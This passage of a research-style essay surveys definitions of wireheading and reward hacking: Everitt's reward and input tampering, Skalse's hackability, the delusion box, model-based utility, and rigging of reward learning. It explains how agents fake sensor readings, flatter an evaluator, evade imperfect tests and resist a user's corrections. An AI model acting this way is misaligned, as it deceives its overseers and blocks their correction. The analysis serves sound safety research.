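*Decoupled feedback* removes this limitation by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and that in each state the agent is told that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. At least one state is not corrupt, and the feedback is the same in both, so it must be true. An ordinary agent, which learns about each state only from that state, would be left with three possible pairs of values: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

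More generally, the agent that treats reward as evidence eventually has no average regret if it can learn about each state from either a safe state or more than 2*q* different states. The first source could be a person who carefully evaluates situations back in the laboratory, and the second could be stories about many different situations.

If no such cross-checks are available, the agent can limit the damage by choosing at random among all the states with high observed rewards, a method called *quantilization*. In an easy world with at most *q* corrupt states, its average regret can be kept to at most

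1 − (1 − √(*q*/|*S*|))².

With one state in a thousand corrupt, that is about 0.06. The paper also reports a simulation on a small board with several good tiles and one corrupt tile. A standard learning method had an average observed reward of 0.924 but an average true reward of 0.009. One version of the quantilizing agent had an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765, although its results varied much more from run to run.

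Although none of these assumptions specifies the true reward, they depend on it, as the certification of trusted cases does, because a state is safe only if its observed and true rewards agree.

### A definition with no channel

If the goal does so much of the work, perhaps a definition doesn't need to mention the measurement channel at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define reward hacking in just this way. They compare two reward functions, which we can think of as a proxy and a true reward. Let *J*₁(*π*) and *J*₂(*π*) be the total reward that policy *π* is expected to earn under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies *π* and *π′* such that

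*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π′*) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π′*).

A pair of reward functions, one a proxy and the other the true reward, is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. A pair can be hackable even if no agent has ever made such a switch.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because the proxy never gives a worse result a higher reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because a clean attic gets a higher proxy reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which have twice the true reward.

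Safe proxies are rare. If the agent may choose among all possible policies, including random ones, a pair can be unhackable only if one function is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The proof is short for policies that can take past events into account. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither function is constant. Then some policy is best by both functions and another is worst by both. Mixing these two gives policies of every value in between. Any policy *π* therefore has the same *J*₁ value as some mixture, and the same *J*₂ value as some mixture, possibly a different one. If the two mixtures differed, a third halfway between them would be better than *π* by one function and worse by the other, making the pair hackable. The mixtures must therefore be the same, so the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

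The definition handles Armstrong's visitors correctly. If the builders want good behaviour, a policy that tricks the tester can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. The pair is unhackable if they want the press, because the two functions are then identical.

But the definition can't separate wireheading from other kinds of reward hacking. If the weather AI's designer really wants good weather, both the domes and the carbon dioxide can raise the proxy while making things worse, yet Armstrong counts only the domes as wireheading. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with the reward process as a special case of reward hacking, and they call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". They point out that a reward function could forbid every kind of tampering, as long as the state records the tampering's effects. Comparing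 the measurement with the goal can show that one no longer tracks the other, but calling the result wireheading also requires knowing something about the channel. Armstrong's own definition refers to both the goal and a narrow measurement channel.

### How much of the goal is needed

Armstrong ends with a weaker claim than his title suggests. He thinks that methods for teaching an AI values, limiting its impact or keeping it open to correction all need at least a partial specification of what people want. He says he has become more convinced of this as he has studied these areas, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

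For wireheading, the part that has to be specified may be quite small. To classify the tricked tester, we need to know that the builders didn't want the press for its own sake, but not what they count as good behaviour. A full specification would pick out one function in *F*, whereas a partial one only has to exclude some. For the weather AI, excluding the functions that track the counter, the readings and the air around the barometers would be enough. An AI that accepted those exclusions would have no reason to build domes, but it might still fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

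## Definitions that rest on the designer's assumptions instead of values

A designer can say when she trusts her reward without saying what she wants from it. She might assume that nobody edits the reward program or pumps air around the barometers. We could then define wireheading as the agent making one of these assumptions false. Everitt and colleagues take this approach in their 2021 paper on reward tampering.

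### Intended conditions

They distinguish the *implemented* reward function, which produces the rewards the agent actually receives, from the *intended* one, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind. Both use the same formula *R*, but with different parameters (adjustable numbers). If *θ*ₜ is the implemented parameter at time *t* and *θ*\* is the intended one, the agent observes *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₜ), whereas the intended reward is *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*\*). The implemented parameter can change at each step, with probability

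*P*(*θ*ₜ₊₁ | *θ*ₜ, *θ*\*, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The intended parameter appears here because people may correct the function to match what they want, and the action *a*ₜ appears because the agent may interfere.

The designer hopes that, under certain stated or tacit conditions, the implemented function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the function when it influences it by breaking one of these conditions. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. The manufacturer had presumably assumed that only its own staff would write updates.

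### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's main example is the gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. If the area contains *D* diamonds and *K* rocks, the reward at each step is

*θ*(diamond) × *D* + *θ*(rock) × *K*,

where each parameter is either −1 or +1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the implemented function starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters change to their intended values. Two other tiles control the parameters directly, and standing on one of them flips its sign. The intended conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the parameter tiles.

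| Reward function | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Reward for one diamond | Reward for one rock | Reward for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After the agent flips the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that plans perfectly will set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. With one object of each kind in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

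The two conditions don't mention diamonds, and they would work equally well for a user who wanted only rocks, because her tile would set the parameters to suit her. With ten kinds of object, the same conditions would cover all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible intended functions. For this group of users, what counts as wireheading under the definition doesn't depend on the goal.

The definition also counts some welcome changes as tampering. From the start, the agent could step once on each parameter tile, which would give it exactly the intended function, but this would still be tampering because it breaks a condition. The user could avoid this by replacing her conditions with a single one, that the implemented function ends up matching the intended one. But then nobody could apply the definition without knowing what she wanted, whereas conditions about particular tiles can be applied without that knowledge.

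### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They define this tampering separately. The designer assumes a relationship between the function's inputs and the features of the world that matter for the task. She allows this relationship to vary a little, since an agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows. The agent tampers with the inputs if it pushes the relationship outside the range she intended.

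In the gridworld version, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes them all. The agent earns the most by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, although the board contains only one real diamond.

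Under this definition, the designer has to specify which features matter. An agent that holds a picture in front of a camera changes how the image depends on the diamonds, but not how the image depends on the full state of the world, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

For the weather AI, the relevant feature is atmospheric pressure, so the domes are input tampering but the carbon dioxide is not. Repairing a stuck barometer isn't tampering either, because it returns the relationship to its intended range. For the hospital, the feature is the pressure in the treatment chambers, so pumping air into them is fine. Naming the feature sets the boundary between the world and the measurement channel, which a causal diagram alone could not do. Doing so requires knowing what the goal is about, as certifying trusted cases does.

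Input tampering is harder to check for than changes to the reward function. The reward function is a program, so an engineer can feed it any input and see what it returns. Testing how the world determines those inputs is much harder, because each test would require setting up a whole state of the world.

### Motives and paths

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. These are causal diagrams that also mark the agent's decisions and rewards. Solid arrows represent possible influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Something can be worth influencing only if it lies on a path from a decision to a reward. If every path from it to a reward goes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible motive for influencing it is to make it more informative. An agent might clean its lens for this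 reason.

In the diagram for rocks and diamonds, one path runs from the agent's action through the positions of the objects to the reward, and another runs through the parameters of the implemented reward function. Because of the second path, the agent may gain from tampering, but the diagram can't show that it does. If the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state, for example, the diagram would look the same, but the agent would gain nothing by changing the function.

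### What the design principles guarantee

Most of the paper's design principles work by removing such paths. The best known is *current-reward-function optimization*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. An ordinary agent at time *k* maximizes the expected value of the first of these sums, while an agent of this kind maximizes the second:

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₜ) and Σ *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₖ).

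The second agent judges every future state by the function it has now. At the start of rocks and diamonds, it values a goal area with one rock and one diamond at 0, even if it plans to flip the diamond parameter first. It values a goal area with just the rock at 1, so flipping the parameter no longer helps.

The agent's function may still change later, so it might gather rocks for a while and then clear them away to make room for diamonds. If it takes such changes into account when it plans, it has a reason to prevent them, so it will walk around the user and keep gathering rocks. This counts as tampering even though its function never changes. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that plans as if it would always act on its present function. This agent has no reason to protect the function or to alter it. In the example, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects its function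 and it gathers diamonds.

| Design principle | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Use the current reward function and plan around later changes | The only possible motive concerning the function is to preserve it | The function is private, scores only states of the world, and gives no information about how the world will change |
| Use the current reward function and ignore later changes | No motive to influence the function | The function is private and scores only states of the world |
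| Learn the function through a process the agent cannot influence | The only possible motive is to obtain better information about the function | Similar to those in the first row |
| Base rewards on the whole history of actions and observations | Some reward function exists that avoids input tampering | Some fixed policy reliably does the task |
| Base rewards on the agent's beliefs and ignore later changes to its predictive model | No motive to influence the predictive model | The reward function is fixed and the model is private |

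"Private" means the function or model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The guarantee for history-based reward functions is the weakest in practice. In the gridworld, such a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then one step right, and then stops. But anyone who could write this function could program the agent to make those moves directly.

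Belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the first model would reward the opposite of the intended behaviour in an agent that used the second.

An agent with no motive to influence its reward function has no motive to tamper with it. The designer therefore has to identify the function but doesn't have to list all her conditions, which is an advantage if she can't think of them all. The guarantee doesn't rule out accidents, such as an agent knocking over the computer that runs the function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't improve a badly written function.

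### One button, two sets of conditions

This approach gives the right verdict on each of the two companies that the same official visits. One company is careful and wants an honest assessment, while the other is impatient and only wants the button pressed.

| | Careful company | Impatient company |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal should track | How well the AI behaves | Whether the official presses the button |
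| Stated conditions | The wire is intact and nobody deceives the official | The wire is intact |
| The AI deceives the official into pressing | Tampering | Not tampering |
| The AI sends a false signal down the wire | Tampering | Tampering |

Armstrong's argument relied on both cases having the same description. Here the descriptions differ, because the companies have written down different conditions. We can apply the definition without knowing what the careful company counts as good behaviour.

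The goal still matters indirectly, since each company chose its conditions with a goal in mind. Let *c*(*G*) be the list that a designer with goal *G* would write. The verdict on action *a* in model *M* is then

*D*(*M*, *a*, *c*(*G*)),

so the goal affects it only through the list. A company that wanted the official to assess the AI's politeness and one that wanted him to assess its accuracy could both use the careful company's conditions. The definition has to distinguish between these companies and the impatient one, but not between politeness and accuracy.

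### When nobody wrote the conditions down

Few designers would think to write down the condition "nobody shall build a dome round the barometer". To recover such a condition, we need to know what the reading was supposed to be about. Philosophers of mind have a similar problem when they try to decide which of the causes in a chain is represented by the signal at the end.

Fred Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" has a well-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Some ocean bacteria cannot live in water that contains oxygen. They have tiny internal magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The internal magnets are then wrong if they represent the direction of oxygen-free sediment, but still right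 if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field.

The domes affect the barometers the same way the bar magnet affects the bacteria. As with the bacteria, whether the barometers' readings are false depends on which cause the readings represent.

Correlation can't settle what a signal means. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, considers an animal whose "horse" signal also fires when it sees a cow at night. If the signal means whatever reliably goes with it, then it means "horse, or cow at night", and the animal hasn't mistaken the cow for a horse. A barometer reading could likewise mean "high pressure in the atmosphere, or a dome".

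Adding instruments doesn't by itself solve the problem. If the bacteria could also detect oxygen-free water by its darkness, their signal could mean "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske proposed that a signal represents the more distant cause if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearer causes would then be complete. This might suit a weather service that keeps adopting new instruments. But philosophers dispute whether the proposal works, and it seems to imply that inborn senses can't misrepresent anything. Dretske later appeared to drop it as a general requirement. The proposal also wouldn't settle what the signal represents for an AI with a fixed set of barometers.

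### Function and history

Another answer relies on function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so, so it can malfunction. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that defenders of this approach regard the standards set by functions as descriptive. Saying that a heart is malfunctioning does not by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything about it. If reward signals had functions of this kind, we could say that one had malfunctioned without judging whether that was bad.

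Ruth Millikan bases what a signal represents on what its users needed. A frog flicks out its tongue when its visual system signals a small, dark, moving object. In the past this fed the frog only if the object was food, so Millikan thinks the signal represents food. Her term *Normal conditions* refers to the circumstances in which earlier uses succeeded and which explain why the system survived. These are a promising substitute for intended conditions that nobody wrote down. When people successfully used barometers in the past, the air around the instruments matched the atmosphere, so a dome over a barometer violates a Normal condition even if nobody thought of domes.

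Karen Neander looks instead at what the signalling system responds to. A frog's eye can't detect whether something is nutritious, so she thinks the signal represents a small, dark, moving object. She rules out nearer causes, such as the light entering the eye, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Similarly, engineers chose instruments that respond to the air around them because responding to that air was a means of responding to the atmosphere.

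The domes produce false readings on both approaches, but the carbon dioxide may do so on only one. Suppose people have always used the barometers to find pleasant weather. On Millikan's approach, the readings would plausibly represent pleasant weather, so the carbon dioxide would make them false. On Neander's approach, the readings would represent atmospheric pressure, because barometers don't respond to whether anyone finds the weather pleasant, so they would be true. Neander's approach therefore matches Armstrong's verdicts better, but that alone isn't a reason to prefer it as a theory of the mind.

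Both approaches also face the problem that selection usually favours a whole chain of effects. In one example, a new form of haemoglobin helps antelopes take up oxygen, which lets them live on higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Each effect helped to preserve the new form, so each has some claim to be its function. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories. The same problem arises for the weather service's barometers, because people kept them for their response to air pressure, for the forecasts this made possible, and for the comfort that good forecasts brought.

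History may also not cover the case. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue pointed out that if none of an animal's ancestors saw a cow at night, selection never worked against mistaking a cow for a horse at night. The commenter suggested looking at future selection instead, so that a response is a mistake if it will be selected against. By this standard, readings under the domes are false if engineers later discover the domes and discard the data. But an AI could then make its own readings true by keeping the engineers from finding out.

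A third difficulty is that a signal may always have been wrong. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have trouble with such cases. Her example is colour. If nothing is really coloured, our experiences of colour are wrong in the same way every time. Similarly, if a barometer had read five hectopascals too high since it was installed, its history would contain no correct reading to compare with the others.

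A system may even have no relevant history. Philosophers discuss Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that forms by chance. On the usual account, his parts have no functions and his thoughts aren't about anything, because he has no ancestors. Many people find this hard to believe, but the corresponding result for AI is easier to accept, because a weather AI that formed by chance would not be measuring anything for anyone. However, a button that a company builds for a single test has no history of selection either, and the company's AI can certainly wirehead.

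We would normally ask what the company built the button for. According to the same encyclopedia entry, an artefact's function can be what its designer or user intended. Engineers can rely on this, but philosophers who want to explain how thoughts can be about anything can't, because an intention is already about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts thoughts with red octagonal road signs, whose meaning depends on social arrangements. A reward signal is more like a road sign, since its meaning can come from the people who set it up.

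This makes the problem easier for AI designers, but the conditions depend on what someone had in mind. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone could recover those conditions from non-mental facts alone. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers said their circle took for granted that theories that attempt this had failed, while the blogger thought the theories had made important progress.

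### Evidence from the way a system works

Even if the physical facts don't settle what a signal means, they can make some answers much more likely than others. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines translating an agent's words "gavagai" and "snark". We suspect that "snark" means fur and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. "Gavagai" probably means a rabbit if the agent expects snark almost whenever there is gavagai, and a cooked meal if it almost never does. The relations between the words are purely syntactic, but they are evidence of meaning because the agent developed them by interacting with the world.

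The same kind of reasoning works for the barometers. Suppose that we initially consider it equally likely that they measure the atmosphere or the air immediately around them, and then we learn that the engineers spaced them evenly over the Earth. If this arrangement has a probability of 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.01 on the second, the probability of the first rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

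This is strong evidence but not proof, and Armstrong gives an example where such evidence can't settle what a word means. If an agent has only ever seen white rabbits, "gavagai" might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" and the agent believes that all rabbits are white. Either way, the agent would behave the same in every situation it has met. Similarly, it can be unclear what engineers mean by "pressure" until someone builds a dome.

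Armstrong concludes that working out what another agent's symbols mean is a messy empirical process. On this view, we can investigate unwritten conditions, and the answer may be well supported but not certain.

### How much the conditions contain

Armstrong also imagines an encyclopedia written in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. A short bilingual text would be enough to make the whole book readable, because the book already describes our world. A designer's conditions may work similarly, as a short addition to a long physical description.

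The conditions may not be short. Everitt and colleagues represent them as a set of state–action pairs. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, specifying such a set requires 400 yes-or-no decisions, while a goal that marks each state as a success or a failure requires only 100. The conditions save effort only when a brief rule covers them, such as "don't step on these tiles".

They also vary in how much they reveal about what the designer values. "The agent doesn't edit the program" reveals very little, and "the readings match the atmosphere" reveals what the goal is about. "The agent doesn't manipulate the official" is more difficult. It can't mean that the AI has no influence on him, because the careful company wants the AI's behaviour to affect his decision. We could instead require that, for any given behaviour, nothing else the AI does changes the chance of a press. But this would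 forbid a clear explanation as well as flattery, as some invented figures show:

| What the AI does | Chance of a press if it behaved well | Chance of a press if it behaved badly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Explains its behaviour clearly | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Flatters the official | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

Both the explanation and the flattery change the chances, but the difference in the last column separates them, because the explanation makes the press a better guide and the flattery makes it almost useless. Nobody can calculate that difference without first sorting good behaviour from bad, which the button was supposed to do. The company could do this for a few carefully examined cases without a complete account of good behaviour, but it would still need some value judgements that didn't come from the button.

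A neutral rule, such as "the AI tells the official nothing false", avoids these judgements but misses flattery and misleading truths. Some conditions have nothing to do with accuracy. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about her preferences. Her answers could make the reward a better guide to those preferences, so a designer who added a condition against interrogation would be doing it to protect the user.

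## What a definition would contribute to building agents that do not wirehead

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, someone found a correct syntactic test for wireheading. A designer could use it in two ways. If her agent plans ahead, she could run the test on each plan and let the agent choose only among those that pass:

choose the plan *a* with the highest expected reward for which *D*(*M*, *a*) = no.

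If her agent learns by trial and error, she could subtract a penalty from its reward during training whenever the test detects wireheading.

The penalty has to be large. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.4 per step, and wireheading yields 1 per step for 1,000 steps. Wireheading gains the agent an extra 600, so a single penalty must exceed 600 to outweigh it. If the designer can check only one run in ten, the penalty must exceed 6,000. A constraint on plans avoids this calculation, but it can only cover consequences that the agent's model predicts. It also has to apply to whole plans, because the weather AI could build its domes through a series of purchases that look harmless one at a time.

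An agent could also interfere with a penalty more easily than with a constraint. A penalty reaches the agent through the same channel as its reward, so an agent that can rewrite its counter can erase the penalty too. A constraint tests the agent's plans before it acts. If the agent planned to disable the test and then rewrite the counter, the current test would reject that plan because it ends in wireheading.

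### What the test would leave undone

A perfect test for wireheading would not prevent specification gaming. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide isn't wireheading, so the weather AI could still do it. The test might even make this more likely. The small domes waste some money but hurt nobody, and an AI that could build them would have no need for anything more drastic. If the test ruled out the domes and every other way of controlling the measurement, releasing the carbon dioxide could become the AI's best remaining plan.

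An imperfect test has a further problem. Suppose it misses 1 per cent of wireheading plans, and the agent considers 500 of them. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one plan gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The agent will probably choose that plan, because wireheading yields more reward than doing the task. *The Pointers Problem*, a forum post about directing an AI at what people value, presents Goodhart's law as an argument that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. The same reasoning applies to an approximate test, since a capable agent searches for the cases where the approximation fails.

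Training has a similar effect without any planning. A penalty discourages only the wireheading that the test detects, so the agent may learn to wirehead in ways the test misses. The designer could instead use the test only to check the finished agent. A pass would then be more informative, but if she retrained the agent every time it failed, she would gradually select for agents that can pass.

### The delusion box

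Other designs use no test and instead change what the agent maximizes. Many of them respond to a thought experiment in Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which gives an ideal agent based on AIXI a *delusion box*. The box stands for any mechanism that lets an agent directly change its own observations. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program *d* to the box. If the world produces the observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*). At first *d* leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program.

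Ring and Orseau considered four agents, which differ in what they try to achieve:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, preferably soon | Produces the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
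| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learning agent, let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence and *r̄* the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

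*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

If *r̄* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.625, and the agent can become much more confident than that by exploring. The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence, because the value it places on reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If three false observations would satisfy the goal and actually achieving it takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

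The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, so it prefers to look at the world. Its designer doesn't have to supply information about what people value, but she also can't get it to do a particular job, such as raising the air pressure.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results without fully proving them. They also argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, if the world can change the agent's code, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Since the box already provides the maximum reward, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code.

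### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, set out mathematically his suggestion of basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. Let *h* be the agent's history of actions and observations, *q* the model that best explains it, and *z* a possible history of the model's hidden states. The utility of *h* is

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*), summed over all *z*.

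In Hibbard's first example, the world consists of three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is normally true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, but one time in a hundred it takes the opposite value. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly states the value of *r*. It also has a delusion box that lets it replace what it sees with anything it chooses.

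An agent that keeps watching will always be right, because *r* is the previous value of *s*. If the agent uses the box, it has to work out *r* from what it last saw, and the random changes gradually make this less reliable. After 70 steps, it would be right only about 72 per cent of the time. The agent therefore leaves the box alone, even though nobody has told it not to use it.

Hibbard demonstrates this by example and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. He notes that if the world had no random changes, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe the world. The agent would then have no reason to value its observations, although it wouldn't gain anything by using the box either.

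The designer has to supply a description that picks out the right part of a model that doesn't exist yet. In the example, the description is "the variable that isn't observed", which works only if there is exactly one. For the weather AI, it might be "the pressure of the atmosphere". If the agent matched this description to the air around the barometers, it would build the domes even though its model of what it was doing was accurate. Hibbard points out that ordinary reinforcement learning also requires the designer to make an assumption about the world, namely that the reward accurately specifies what the agent should do.

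*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), a short note, applies the idea to people. Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. He accepts that the method requires an accurate model, but thinks an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as possibly mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

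### Learning the utility function from reward

For many tasks, nobody can write the utility function that Hibbard's agent needs. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. One of their examples shows that this alone doesn't prevent wireheading.

A chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions:

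| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| *u*₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also fix its reward sensor at any value. If it loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1, it will conclude from this false reward that *u*₂ is correct, because only *u*₂ gives a loss a value of 1. It will then value the loss at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, so it chooses to lose.

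The remedy is the matching rule described earlier. In every state *s* that an action might lead to, the probability *B*(*r* | *s*) of receiving each reward *r* must equal the probability *C*(*r* | *s*) that the true utility function assigns the value *r* to *s*.

If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to receive 1, but the true utility function assigns 1 to a loss with a probability of only 1/3. The rule excludes this action. With a working sensor, the expected utility of losing is

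2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The rule works because it keeps the agent from expecting its own action to shift its beliefs about the true utility function. Let *C*(*u*) be the agent's initial probability for *u*, and *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) its probability after receiving *r* in *s*. By Bayes' theorem,

*C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*) *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*).

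We multiply this by *B*(*r* | *s*) and add up the results for all *r* to find the probability that the agent expects to give *u* afterwards. If *B* and *C* are equal, they cancel, and the sum is *C*(*u*). The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your mind about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

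The designer has to supply the candidate utility functions and their initial probabilities, which must agree with the agent's predictions about reward whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating the probabilities from a few states where someone is sure that the sensor works, much like the trusted cases used in anomaly detection. In a small simulation with ten candidate functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. With most settings, the rule allowed the new agent to choose only states where the sensor was working.

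The choice of candidate utility functions also matters, because some may directly favour a distorted signal. A designer who wants a high voltage from a reward box has such a function, and the rule wouldn't stop an agent from acting on it. The theory also covers only one action followed by one reward.

The rule can also permit a harmful distortion. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ are equally likely, and the agent reverses its sensor so that −1 becomes 1 and 1 becomes −1. After a loss, each reading still has a probability of 1/2, so the rule permits the reversal, but the agent will always learn the wrong function. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ instead have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the rule forbids the reversal. (Everitt and Hutter list it as permitted in that case too, but this doesn't seem to follow from their definition.) They argue that the agent is unlikely to cause a permitted distortion because it gains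 no advantage from one.

### Rigging and influencing

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study this gap more generally. They call a way of learning a reward function *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy can't change which function it expects to learn, averaged over the possibilities. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the state of the world already determines the function, or at least the probability of each function, so that the agent can only discover it. If *μ* is a possible world and *h* a complete history, the second condition requires that

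*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*), summed over all *μ*.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. What the parents would say determines which properties the process has:

| What the parents would say | Can the child rig it? | Can the child influence it? |
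|---|---|---|
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal probability | No | No |

In the second row, each parent gives each answer half the time, so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

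Influence can do damage even when rigging is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess agent that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. It is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal. The reversed reward sensor depends on the same gap between preventing rigging and preventing influence.

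Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose a child learns which career to value by asking a parent. The mother would say banker, which gives the child a reward of 10 for becoming a banker. The father would say doctor, which gives a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. Now subtract 1 from the reward for asking the mother, whichever career the child adopts. The child will still ask her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet with either reward function held fixed, the child would have received 1 more by asking the father.

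An agent may also avoid learning. In a simulation on a small board, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent never asked them. While undecided, it weighted the two careers equally, so it went to collect the banker's money, expecting a reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, it received −0.1, but it could have received 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell an agent to maximize whatever reward they will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximize the reward they *would have* written if they had never switched it on, it learns nothing about that reward by writing in the envelope. In the simulation, an agent of this kind followed the advice the mother would have given and went straight to the stethoscope.

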